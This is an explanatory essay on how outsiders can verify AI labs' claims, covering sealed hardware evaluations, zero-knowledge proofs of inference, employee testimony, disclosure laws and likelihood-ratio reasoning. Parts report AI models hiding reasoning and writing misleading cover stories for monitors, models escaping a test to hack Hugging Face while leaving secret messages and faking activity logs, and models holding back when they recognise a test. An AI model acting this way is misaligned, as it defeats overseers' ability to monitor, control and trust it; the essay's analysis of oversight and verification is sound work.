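*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a system that Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues designed and built to run safety tests this way. The version below adds public commitments before the test begins. Suppose an evaluator has 500 secret questions about hacking, and a lab says its unreleased model can answer most of them.

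1. **The lab commits to its weights.** It publishes their hash. This proves that the lab can't swap in another model later without anyone noticing. Readers still have to trust the lab when it says that these weights belong to the model it has been talking about.
2. **The evaluator commits to its test.** It publishes a hash of the questions, the marking program and the pass mark. This proves that the evaluator didn't change the test after seeing the score. Readers have to trust that the test is sensible and that the evaluator hasn't shown the lab the questions.
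3. **The test runs in sealed hardware.** The chip first attests that it is running the approved program. The lab and the evaluator check this, then send in their files in encrypted form. The program computes the hashes of both files, so anyone can compare them with the published ones. Everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, the people who checked the program, and whoever has physical access to the machine.
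4. **The chip signs the score.** The signed statement links the score to the hashes of the model and the test, and goes into a public log. This proves that these weights got this score on these questions. Readers have to judge for themselves what the score means.

Letting only the score leave the sealed area protects the lab. If the marking program could print any output, a dishonest evaluator could use it to copy out the weights piece by piece. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 carries less than seven bits of information, while the weights of a large model take up trillions of bits.

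A sealed test also benefits the evaluator, who can reuse the questions on the next model because the lab never sees them. By contrast, OpenAI had access to most of the FrontierMath problems before it announced o3's score.

In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the same hardware can later run the model for users and sign each reply, so a customer could check that a reply came from the model that got the published score. Each check covers only that reply, and it works only if the lab runs the service in sealed hardware.

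### What the sealed test cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested their system on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is tiny compared with a frontier model. They used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors rather than the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run AI models. They compressed the model's weights to four bits each to fit it into memory. They then sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation.

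The sealed system produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 for the same model on a GPU. A 10,000-token answer, which is not unusual for a model that reasons at length, would take about an hour and a half. Schnabl and colleagues' prices are $5.80 per 100,000 tokens for the sealed version and $0.12 for the GPU, a ratio of about 48. They also report a cost 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that figure is for an ordinary, unsealed processor.

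The compressed model scored 51.4% on the knowledge test, and the uncompressed one scored 58.9%. Part of that gap came from a shorter context size, but the signed score still belonged to a somewhat weaker version of the model. The design includes a step in which the hardware certifies that one model is a compressed copy of another, which shows where the copy came from but not that it behaves the same way.

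Most of the extra cost came from avoiding GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on GPUs with built-in sealing to cost perhaps five times as much as normal. They wrote in 2025 that such GPUs couldn't yet be combined, which ruled out any model too big for one GPU. They thought OpenMined's earlier use of sealed hardware for evaluations was hard to generalise and reproduce.

Labs have their own reasons to build this technology. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents it as a way to secure model weights and users' data. Bicakci reports that Microsoft already runs a language model service in sealed virtual machines, with a public policy that lists the approved versions. If a lab already uses sealed hardware to protect its weights from theft, running an evaluator's test on that hardware should take fairly little extra work.

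### Trusting the chip

A sealed test requires people to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the lab, which is not always an improvement. In the *Attestable Audits* prototype, everyone had to trust Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, so a sceptic might reasonably prefer another company's chips for a test of Claude.

One answer is to run the same test on chips from several manufacturers and let readers choose which signature to trust. But each extra machine holds another copy of the weights and the questions, so a flaw in any machine could leak both. Researchers have found such flaws, including some that let attackers infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use.

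The machine's location also matters. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the guarantee on its H100 chip. That exclusion is tolerable when the threat is a burglar or a dishonest cloud employee, but much more worrying if the machine is in the lab's own building, because the lab would have unlimited time alone with it and the most to gain from a false score. A neutral data centre would be better, and an official can easily ask where the test took place.

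Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation ties a test to particular kinds of chip, and that the confidential GPU systems don't cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. A lab whose model runs on those chips would have to convert it for different hardware before the test.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

Zero-knowledge proofs don't rely on any manufacturer. For example, you can convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls, one red and one green, are different colours without revealing which is red. Your friend holds the balls behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You then say whether your friend swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend is convinced but still doesn't know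 which ball is red.

The same idea works for a language model, whose reply is the result of billions of multiplications and additions.

1. The lab's computer records the steps in a huge table, where every number has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule.
2. It treats the numbers in the table as points on a mathematical curve, called a polynomial, and calculates many more points on the same curve.
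3. It commits to all of these points.
4. A random choice decides which points it has to open, and the checker tests whether the rules hold there.

This works because two different polynomial curves can meet at only a limited number of points, so one false number in the table changes the curve almost everywhere. If the polynomial has a degree of a million, for example, a false curve can match the true one at no more than a million points. If the checker picks a point at random from 2^64 options, the chance of picking one where the curves match is at most about 1 in 18 trillion. Random numbers mixed into the table beforehand keep the opened points from revealing anything about the weights.

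In practice, the lab's computer generates the proof without exchanging messages with the checker. It derives the "random" choice from a hash of its own commitment, so it can't predict the choice before committing. The result is a file that anyone can check at any time. Cryptographers call this kind of proof a zkSNARK when it is also short.

### FlashProve

Until recently, these proofs were far too slow for large models. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described the best ones as thousands of times slower than running the model normally. Two months later, Bicakci still considered them too computationally demanding for models with tens of billions of parameters.

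On 2 November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. The provider commits to its weights once, then attaches to each reply a proof that those weights produced it. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic had publicly committed to building such a prototype, and it has now done so.

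Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for any one token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the main performance figures. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and the commitment can then be used for roughly 16 million requests. A single H100 chip proves about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

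Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that only one proof existed for this model before FlashProve, and that it took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens. FlashProve would take about nine seconds, although the hardware may not be comparable.

Such proofs are already practical for some evaluations. If each of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions fills a 1,024-token request and the model answers with a single letter, one H100 could generate proofs for all the answers in about half an hour, and an outsider could check them in about an hour. The proofs would take up 3.7 gigabytes.

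For longer tests, an evaluator could ask for proofs of only some replies. The lab would first commit to all its replies, and the evaluator would then choose which ones it had to prove. If 5% of the replies were false, a random sample of 100 would include at least one false reply 99.4% of the time. In a test with 10,000 replies of similar length, the lab would have to prove only 1% of them. At 72 to 94 times the normal cost per reply, those proofs would add 72% to 94% to the cost of the test.

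Unlike in a sealed test, the lab must see the questions, because it runs the model on its own machines. It can't train the committed model on them, because it committed to that model before seeing them, but it could train the next one. An evaluator who uses FlashProve therefore needs new questions each time.

### What FlashProve checks

By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the one the model ranks as most likely to come next. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that an optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but with a looser test. FlashProve also doesn't check sampling, the random choice among likely tokens that most chatbots make, and it would accept a reply the provider had cut short. Solberg works on a rival system, which may explain why *Sable* dwells on these gaps, but they matter to anyone who wants proof of a long answer.

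Sable proves the whole reply, including the sampling and where it stops. It handles up to 16,384 tokens at once, sixteen times as many as in FlashProve's tests. However, its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights. It therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

| System | Model | Reported proving time |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Up to 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes per inference |
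| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds on a CPU |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion parameters, 17 billion active | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve-Next (2026) | 0.6 billion parameters | 450 seconds per proof |

The times come from different hardware and cover different guarantees, so they show what is now possible more than which system is fastest. The startup Attestable has also announced a speed of 53 tokens a second on a 31-billion-parameter model, but noze reports that, as of 12 August, the company had published nothing that would let anyone rerun its benchmarks.

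A less obvious weakness of FlashProve and Sable is that they don't prove results from the model that companies normally run. Models use decimal numbers that the computer rounds after each step, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. On most computers, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. A proof needs one definite answer, so both systems replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers.

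The replacement is close to the original but not identical. The most likely token differed between FlashProve's version and the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the differences were independent, a 100-token passage would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching at every position, even at the lower rate. Most of these differences may be harmless, since two tokens can be almost equally likely. On a broad knowledge test, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 81.8%, and the original scored 83.2%.

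But the change can also affect how a model behaves. When Solberg gave Qwen3-32B 1,319 maths problems, the original began 92 of its answers in a chatty, step-by-step style, and the whole-number version began 527 that way. If rounding can change a model's style that much, it might also change how often the model refuses a dangerous request. A lab could avoid the problem by giving its customers and staff the whole-number version. Solberg estimates that this version would generate text at 79% of the speed of a common compressed version when serving 32 requests at once.

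FlashProve-Next instead leaves the original model unchanged and checks random pieces of the computation, allowing for small rounding errors. Song, an independent researcher, acknowledges that at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still be within the rules. Lowering that limit to 10% would take 2,073 samples instead of 315, or about 6.6 times as much work. The defaults would catch a provider that sent a request to a cheaper model, since every step would then be wrong, but not one that carefully skipped part of the computation.

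### Who checks the proof system

Anthropic published FlashProve's code, so outsiders who use it to check AI labs' claims, possibly including Anthropic's own, don't have to take the company's word that the software works. Claude helped build FlashProve, and Anthropic acknowledged that Claude's choices can be hard to audit. The team therefore proved the main security properties in Lean and wrote a second, slower checker in Lean as a reference. The two checkers agreed on every test proof.

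FlashProve exists as a paper, a formal description in Lean and a working program, and Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't guarantee that all three match. Someone still has to read the Lean statements and confirm that they describe what the program should do. The software that creates the proofs has not been formally verified. A mistake there would mainly hurt the lab, because it could produce proofs that fail or leak information about the weights. The greater risk to outsiders is a mistake in the checking program, which could lead them to accept a false claim.

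Constantin quotes Anthropic calling the work "intermediate progress". It would be premature for a regulator to require such proofs for every reply, but a lab could reasonably start trying to prove one important result about an unreleased model this way.

### What a signed score can't settle

An official often wants to know about the model that a lab's own engineers are using, but none of these tools shows that it is the model the lab committed to. A lab could commit to one set of weights, get an excellent score, and give its staff another set. This could happen without bad intent if the lab updates the model after the test, because changing even one weight produces a new hash, which the signed score doesn't cover. The hash also covers only the weights, and the same model may be much more dangerous with internet access, different instructions or a better scaffold.

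The lab could attach a proof to every reply that its staff receive, but outsiders would see proofs only for the replies it declared. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) discusses a similar problem with agreements to pause training. Checking that a lab's declared computers run only permitted models must be combined with measures to account for undeclared computation. If a tenth of a lab's chips are missing from its declaration, even perfect proofs from the other nine-tenths don't show what the missing chips are doing.

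All three tools also need the lab's cooperation. Without it, outsiders can only compare a public service's behaviour with that of the model it is supposed to be running. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that existing methods of comparison often accuse honest companies. Three of the six methods tested rejected every honest service that had only switched off the model's reasoning mode. When the researchers compared a service with just one standard setup, quadrupling the amount of testing raised the average rate of false accusations from 23.7% to 37.0%, because the tests became better at detecting harmless differences. Comparing the service with every permitted setup kept the rate below 4%. Even this method can't test a model that only the lab's staff can use.

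Proving that a test ran correctly doesn't show that the test was any good. A signed score of 100% could come from a test of ten easy questions. An evaluator could publish its questions after the test so that others could judge them, but then it couldn't use them again. It might instead publish a random tenth of them, which would give readers a fair idea of the rest.

It is hardest to establish that the model was performing as well as it could. A high score on new, difficult questions is strong evidence that a model is capable, since it is very hard to get one by accident. A low score could mean that the model is weak, but the chip would sign the same score if the evaluator had given the model too little time or poor tools, if the lab had committed to a version it had trained to refuse, or if the model had recognised the test and held back.

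These tools are therefore much better at supporting alarming claims than reassuring ones. A lab that says its model can help a novice make a biological weapon can't safely publish the transcripts. A sealed test could confirm part of the claim without anyone reading the model's answers. An automatic grader would have to mark them, and experts would first have to check the grader on safer material. If such tests become cheap, a lab that makes this kind of claim will no longer be able to refuse one on the grounds that the evidence is too dangerous to show.

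## Testimony from staff and disclosure required by law

Sealed tests and cryptographic proofs work only if the lab cooperates. But outsiders also learn things a lab didn't choose to publish, because employees talk and some laws require companies to report on their models.

### What employees told Axios

In the November 2026 Axios report, Mills described lab employees who fear releasing their companies' strongest internal models. The more than two dozen sources said these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees also thought their executives had lost touch with how serious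 the risks were.

Neither company denied any of this in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security. A company has many reasons not to argue with its staff in public, so the lack of a denial is only weak confirmation.

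Readers can't tell from the article who the sources are, what each of them saw, or how many of their colleagues disagree. The phrase "familiar with the internal debates" could describe someone who watched a model break out of a test or someone who only heard about it secondhand.

The number of sources doesn't show how common the view is. Suppose the two companies have 8,000 employees between them (an invented figure). If 5% thought the models were too dangerous to release, that would be 400 people, and a good reporter could find two dozen of them, just as they could if 60% thought so. Petitions are a little better because readers can count the signatures. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower development. But people can want slower development without thinking that any particular model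 is too dangerous to release.

Readers can check part of the story against Anthropic's own documents. Anthropic's August risk report described an unreleased "Model 2" that staff used heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said the model was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the jump wasn't like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. It had no plans to release Model 2 and said it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to release. So Anthropic has confirmed that its staff use stronger models than the public can, but it gave a more ordinary reason for keeping this one internal. The people who spoke to Mills three months later may have had newer models in mind.

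### Judging a witness

An anonymous source risks little by exaggerating, and readers can't check the person's job or earlier statements, so they have to trust that the reporter did. But anonymity also lets people say things they could be fired for saying, so a reader who ignored every anonymous source would miss some of the most important testimony.

Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), spoke under his own name. Fortune (2026) quotes his warning that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He gave up a job at a company that went public within three months, so he very probably believes what he says. But his warning is mostly a judgement about where the companies are heading. His sincerity doesn't make that judgement right, and many colleagues with similar information chose to stay.

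Testimony is stronger when it costs the witness money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later let him keep them. It is harder to tell whether Mills's sources stood to gain or lose from what they said. Lab employees often own shares, and a model too dangerous to sell brings in no revenue. But a warning that a model is dangerous can also impress investors, and safety researchers may want more staff and influence for their teams.

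First-hand observations deserve more weight than relayed ones, partly because people tend to drop qualifications when they repeat a story. "The model got past the monitor in two of 50 tests" can easily become "they can't control the model". A reporter can help by saying how many sources saw the test or its results themselves.

Testimony also deserves more weight if later evidence could prove it wrong. If an employee says that a named model escaped its test environment twice in October, an evaluator with access to the logs could disprove this if it were false. Hardly anything could refute a statement that the gap between AI's power and human control is widening.

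### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for it.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Kelvin Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) but didn't disclose what the violations were.

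Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts on X.

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, but didn't put in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while the work was going on.
- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, she had asked the IT department to remove it, and it hadn't done so. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
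- Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. The letter states that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything and understood that senior colleagues supported the work. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

The three also deny leaking information about a less monitorable model design to *The Information*, a technology news site. They point out that its article undermined their own work.

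These accounts are less contradictory than they seem, because the researchers could have broken a rule in good faith while doing safety work with outsiders. The main dispute is why OpenAI fired them for it, and outsiders have no direct evidence about that. Both sides also have an interest in their own account, since the researchers want to clear their names and OpenAI doesn't want to look as if it punishes safety staff.

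The researchers' account is more specific, so OpenAI could refute it more easily if it were false. The IT department should have a record of Wang's request, and METR knows what Korbak told it. OpenAI may have legal reasons not to discuss former employees. The three researchers could offer to let OpenAI publish its findings about them, and if OpenAI still refused, readers should find their account still more credible.

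The dismissals also affect how to interpret silence from other staff. Suppose 20 employees know about a serious problem and each independently has a 10% chance of telling someone outside. The chance that at least one of them does is about 88%. If the dismissals cut each person's chance to 2%, that falls to 33%, so hearing nothing would be much less reassuring.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their firing to end its work with METR, but METR was still one of the four evaluators in OpenAI's November programme. The letter also warned that evaluators might get much more limited access, and the narrow terms of some of the evaluators' agreements make this warning harder to discount. Employees also kept talking. Mills published the Axios report about seven weeks after the dismissals, though its sources were careful to stay anonymous.

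### The right to warn

Lab employees began publicly demanding protection in June 2024, when 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, six of them anonymously. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, but many of the risks a company could take with AI were not yet illegal. Until a few weeks before the letter, OpenAI had also been asking departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

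The signatories wanted companies to stop banning criticism about risks and to support open discussion. They asked for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who went public after these routes had failed.

The California Legislature granted part of this in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It bars a lab from punishing a covered employee for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues that the lab is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If a fired employee shows that such a report contributed to the dismissal, the lab has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway. Large labs must also run an anonymous internal reporting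 channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

"Covered employee" means someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger while preparing training data might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations, but it may not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments that narrowed eligibility.

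Journalists and outside evaluators aren't on SB 53's list of people an employee can safely tell, so the law's new protections wouldn't cover an employee who talked to Mills, and probably wouldn't cover one who talked to METR.

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, originally had a section protecting employees and contractors, but legislators removed it from the final version, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The European Union comes closest to what the 2024 letter asked for, though most of the people who build frontier models work in California. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of its AI Act, and it can protect a worker who goes public after regulators fail to act.

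### What labs have to disclose

California lets labs design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives officials some means of checking it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains this approach and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. The table compares California and New York with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act.

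| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main disclosures | Safety framework, report on each new model, critical incidents, risks from internal use | Safety framework, report on each new model, critical incidents | Safety framework, report on each new model, serious incidents |
| Who receives the confidential part | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
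| What the public sees | The framework and model reports, with redactions | The framework and model reports | Summaries, where they are needed to assess or reduce risks |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, but the Commission has been able to fine companies under the Act since August 2026 |

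SB 53's main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved.

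The law requires the public model report only when a lab makes a model available to others, so a model that only staff use doesn't need one. For risks from internal use, the lab sends the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal for these summaries. The state's public records law doesn't apply to them, so a journalist can't obtain one by filing a request.

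An outsider can still ask a lab whether it has submitted its summaries on time, since a yes or no would reveal no secrets. At a hearing in August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. The law may also give a lab a reason to assess less. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that a company has an incentive to skip an assessment or do it badly if a reporting duty depends on that assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for it.

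SB 53 lets a lab cut material from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The lab must describe what kind of material it cut and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. Avoiding embarrassment isn't a permitted reason, so a reader who finds an unexplained gap in one of these documents has a legal reason to complain.

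New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the Department of Financial Services will be able to write detailed rules under the act. Labs will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the final version also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level.

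OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU code in 2025, but Meta refused. Signatories send the European AI Office a report on each of their most capable models by the time they release it on the market, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. Officials therefore see much more than the public does. A company may use a model internally without ever putting it on the market, so this report could come too late to help anyone judge internal use.

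SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company its main duties cover, while the EU could fine a company with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million. Readers can trust a disclosure more when lying in it would be expensive, although a lab caught lying to a regulator would probably lose more from the scandal than from California's fine.

### An attack that wasn't reportable

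California learned from OpenAI's public announcement that the company's models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under state law.

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of its four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena thought the deception was arguable but the increase in catastrophic risk was hard to establish.

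The case for reporting got stronger a few weeks after Snow spoke. METR's investigation found that the models had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deception. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. The lab would still have to decide whether this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which may take a long investigation. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes companies establish these facts before reporting, when a report is meant to help officials establish them.

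METR could investigate only because OpenAI gave it access, and OpenAI set limits on the investigation. It covered 18 days in June and July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. METR also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. California's attorney general has announced his own investigation, which could cover the questions METR agreed to leave out.

An outsider should therefore conclude very little from the lack of news about SB 53 incidents. The law's definition of an incident leaves out most of what readers would want to know about, and the reports are confidential. From 2027 the state must publish separate annual summaries of incident reports and employee reports, with identifying details removed. A low number of reported incidents would be only mildly reassuring until the definition changes.

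California's AI law, SB 53, may change soon. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen it. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) reports that on 18 November state officials recommended wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout training and use, and the power to order an emergency shutdown. Labs don't have to follow these recommendations yet.

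### Claims made to investors

Securities law gives labs another reason to be accurate. In October 2026, a few weeks before going public, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, as Infobae reported that month. Anthropic had already published a figure of over 80% for May, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. The numbers are similar, but Anthropic could get into much more trouble if the one in the filing were false.

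US law is strictest about the registration statement, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. If it contains a false or misleading statement that would matter to a reasonable investor, people who bought those shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. They can also sue its directors and the banks that managed the sale, who can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. So lawyers for several parties will usually ask the company to show where a number came from before it goes into the document.

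A company can also break the law with a blog post. But investors who sue over one generally have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the statement affected their decision or the share price. This is much harder, especially if the shares weren't yet trading. The difference shrinks once a company is listed, because a post can then move the price within minutes.

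Regulators have acted over this kind of claim. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, had misled investors about its AI for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order-takers, but the vast majority of orders needed human help.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage it. The ban applies outside securities filings, including in blog posts and interviews, but it excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The claim "our model can't help anyone build a biological weapon" is clearly a statement about catastrophic risk, while a figure for how much code Claude wrote probably isn't.

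Legal risk makes a company less likely to invent a number, but it doesn't make the number more useful. Anthropic also reported in the filing that daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level. It had previously published a figure of eight times for the second quarter. If both counts measured the same thing, output per engineer would have risen more than fivefold in about three months. They probably measured different things, since the earlier count was of code merged by the typical engineer. Both figures could be legally defensible, but a reader still couldn't use them to work out how much faster the work was going.

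Investors usually sue over risks that a company left out of its filings, not over risks it exaggerated. A company can therefore list an alarming possibility with little legal risk, and readers shouldn't treat such a warning as a confession. But a company can't safely describe an event as a possibility once it knows the event has happened. In 2021 a US appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for repeating general warnings about security problems after it had discovered a real one. In November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. If it had already concluded that it had met the threshold, it would have had a legal reason not to write this. The statement is therefore some evidence that Anthropic hadn't reached that conclusion, though not that the conclusion would have been wrong.

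## Deciding how far to believe a claim and whether to act on it

The evidence about a lab's claim is usually mixed, so a reader needs a method for combining it. For example, an alignment researcher outside the labs might spend a year developing a method for detecting when a model is lying, and a lab might then announce that the method fails on its newest unreleased model. The researcher can't run that model but has to decide how likely the claim is to be true and whether to change plans because of it.

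### Likelihood ratios

The researcher begins with a prior, which is how probable the claim seemed before the announcement. Suppose it was 20%, because the method has worked on every public model but similar methods have sometimes failed on stronger ones. (This figure and the others in the example are invented.)

The next step is to estimate how likely the lab would be to announce that the method fails, both if it does fail and if it works. If the method fails, there might be a 60% chance of the announcement, since labs don't publish everything they find. If the method works, there might still be a 15% chance, perhaps because the lab's test has a bug or because the lab prefers its own method. Dividing 0.6 by 0.15 gives a likelihood ratio of 4. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false.

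A ratio of 4 should raise a listener's confidence in this claim from 20% to 50%. In 100 cases like this one, the claim is true in 20, and the lab makes the announcement in 12 of those. The claim is false in the other 80, and the lab makes the announcement in 12 of those too. The claim is therefore true in 12 of the 24 cases in which the lab makes the announcement.

The calculation is quicker with odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 4 gives 4 to 4, or 50%. Suppose an outside evaluator then examines the lab's data and agrees with the lab. If that agreement is also four times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds rise to 16 to 4, or 80%.

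Other evidence works the same way. If the lab refuses to publish something it could easily have published, the refusal has a ratio below 1 and lowers the odds. The record of the lab's past claims helps the researcher estimate the 15%.

People often give only one of the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio. In 1999 an English jury wrongly convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons after a paediatrician testified that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was one in 73 million. Even if that figure had been right, the jury needed to compare it with the chance of a mother murdering two babies, which is also extremely small. Similarly, a lab could report that its result had only a 1% chance of occurring if the method worked. If the result had a 2% chance of occurring when the method fails, the ratio is only 2, and the result is weak evidence that the method fails.

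The inputs are guesses, so it is worth trying others. With a prior of 10% and a ratio of 2 for the announcement, the researcher would end up at 18%. With a prior of 40% and a ratio of 6, the result would be 80%. Even across a range this wide, the best course of action may be the same.

### Five colleagues and one dashboard

Suppose that, instead of a review, the researcher hears from five people at the lab who all agree that the method fails. If each were an independent witness with a ratio of 4, the combined ratio would be 4⁵, or 1,024. That would raise the researcher's belief from 20% to 99.6%.

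But suppose all five read the result off the same internal dashboard. If the dashboard has a bug, all five are wrong. Goldman (2001) proves the general point in *Experts*. Once one person has stated a view, a second person's agreement has its own likelihood ratio, which is the chance that they would agree if the view is true divided by the chance that they would agree if it is false. If the two chances are equal, the ratio is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. This holds even if both chances are only 40%.

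The other four colleagues help a little, because they make it less likely that the first one misread the dashboard or lied. Suppose 10 of the 15 percentage points for a false claim came from possible bugs and the other five from one person's mistake or dishonesty. Five matching accounts would nearly eliminate those five points. The ratio would then be about 0.6 / 0.10 = 6, and the researcher's belief would be about 60%. Likewise, the two dozen people who spoke to Axios may have been reacting to the same few tests.

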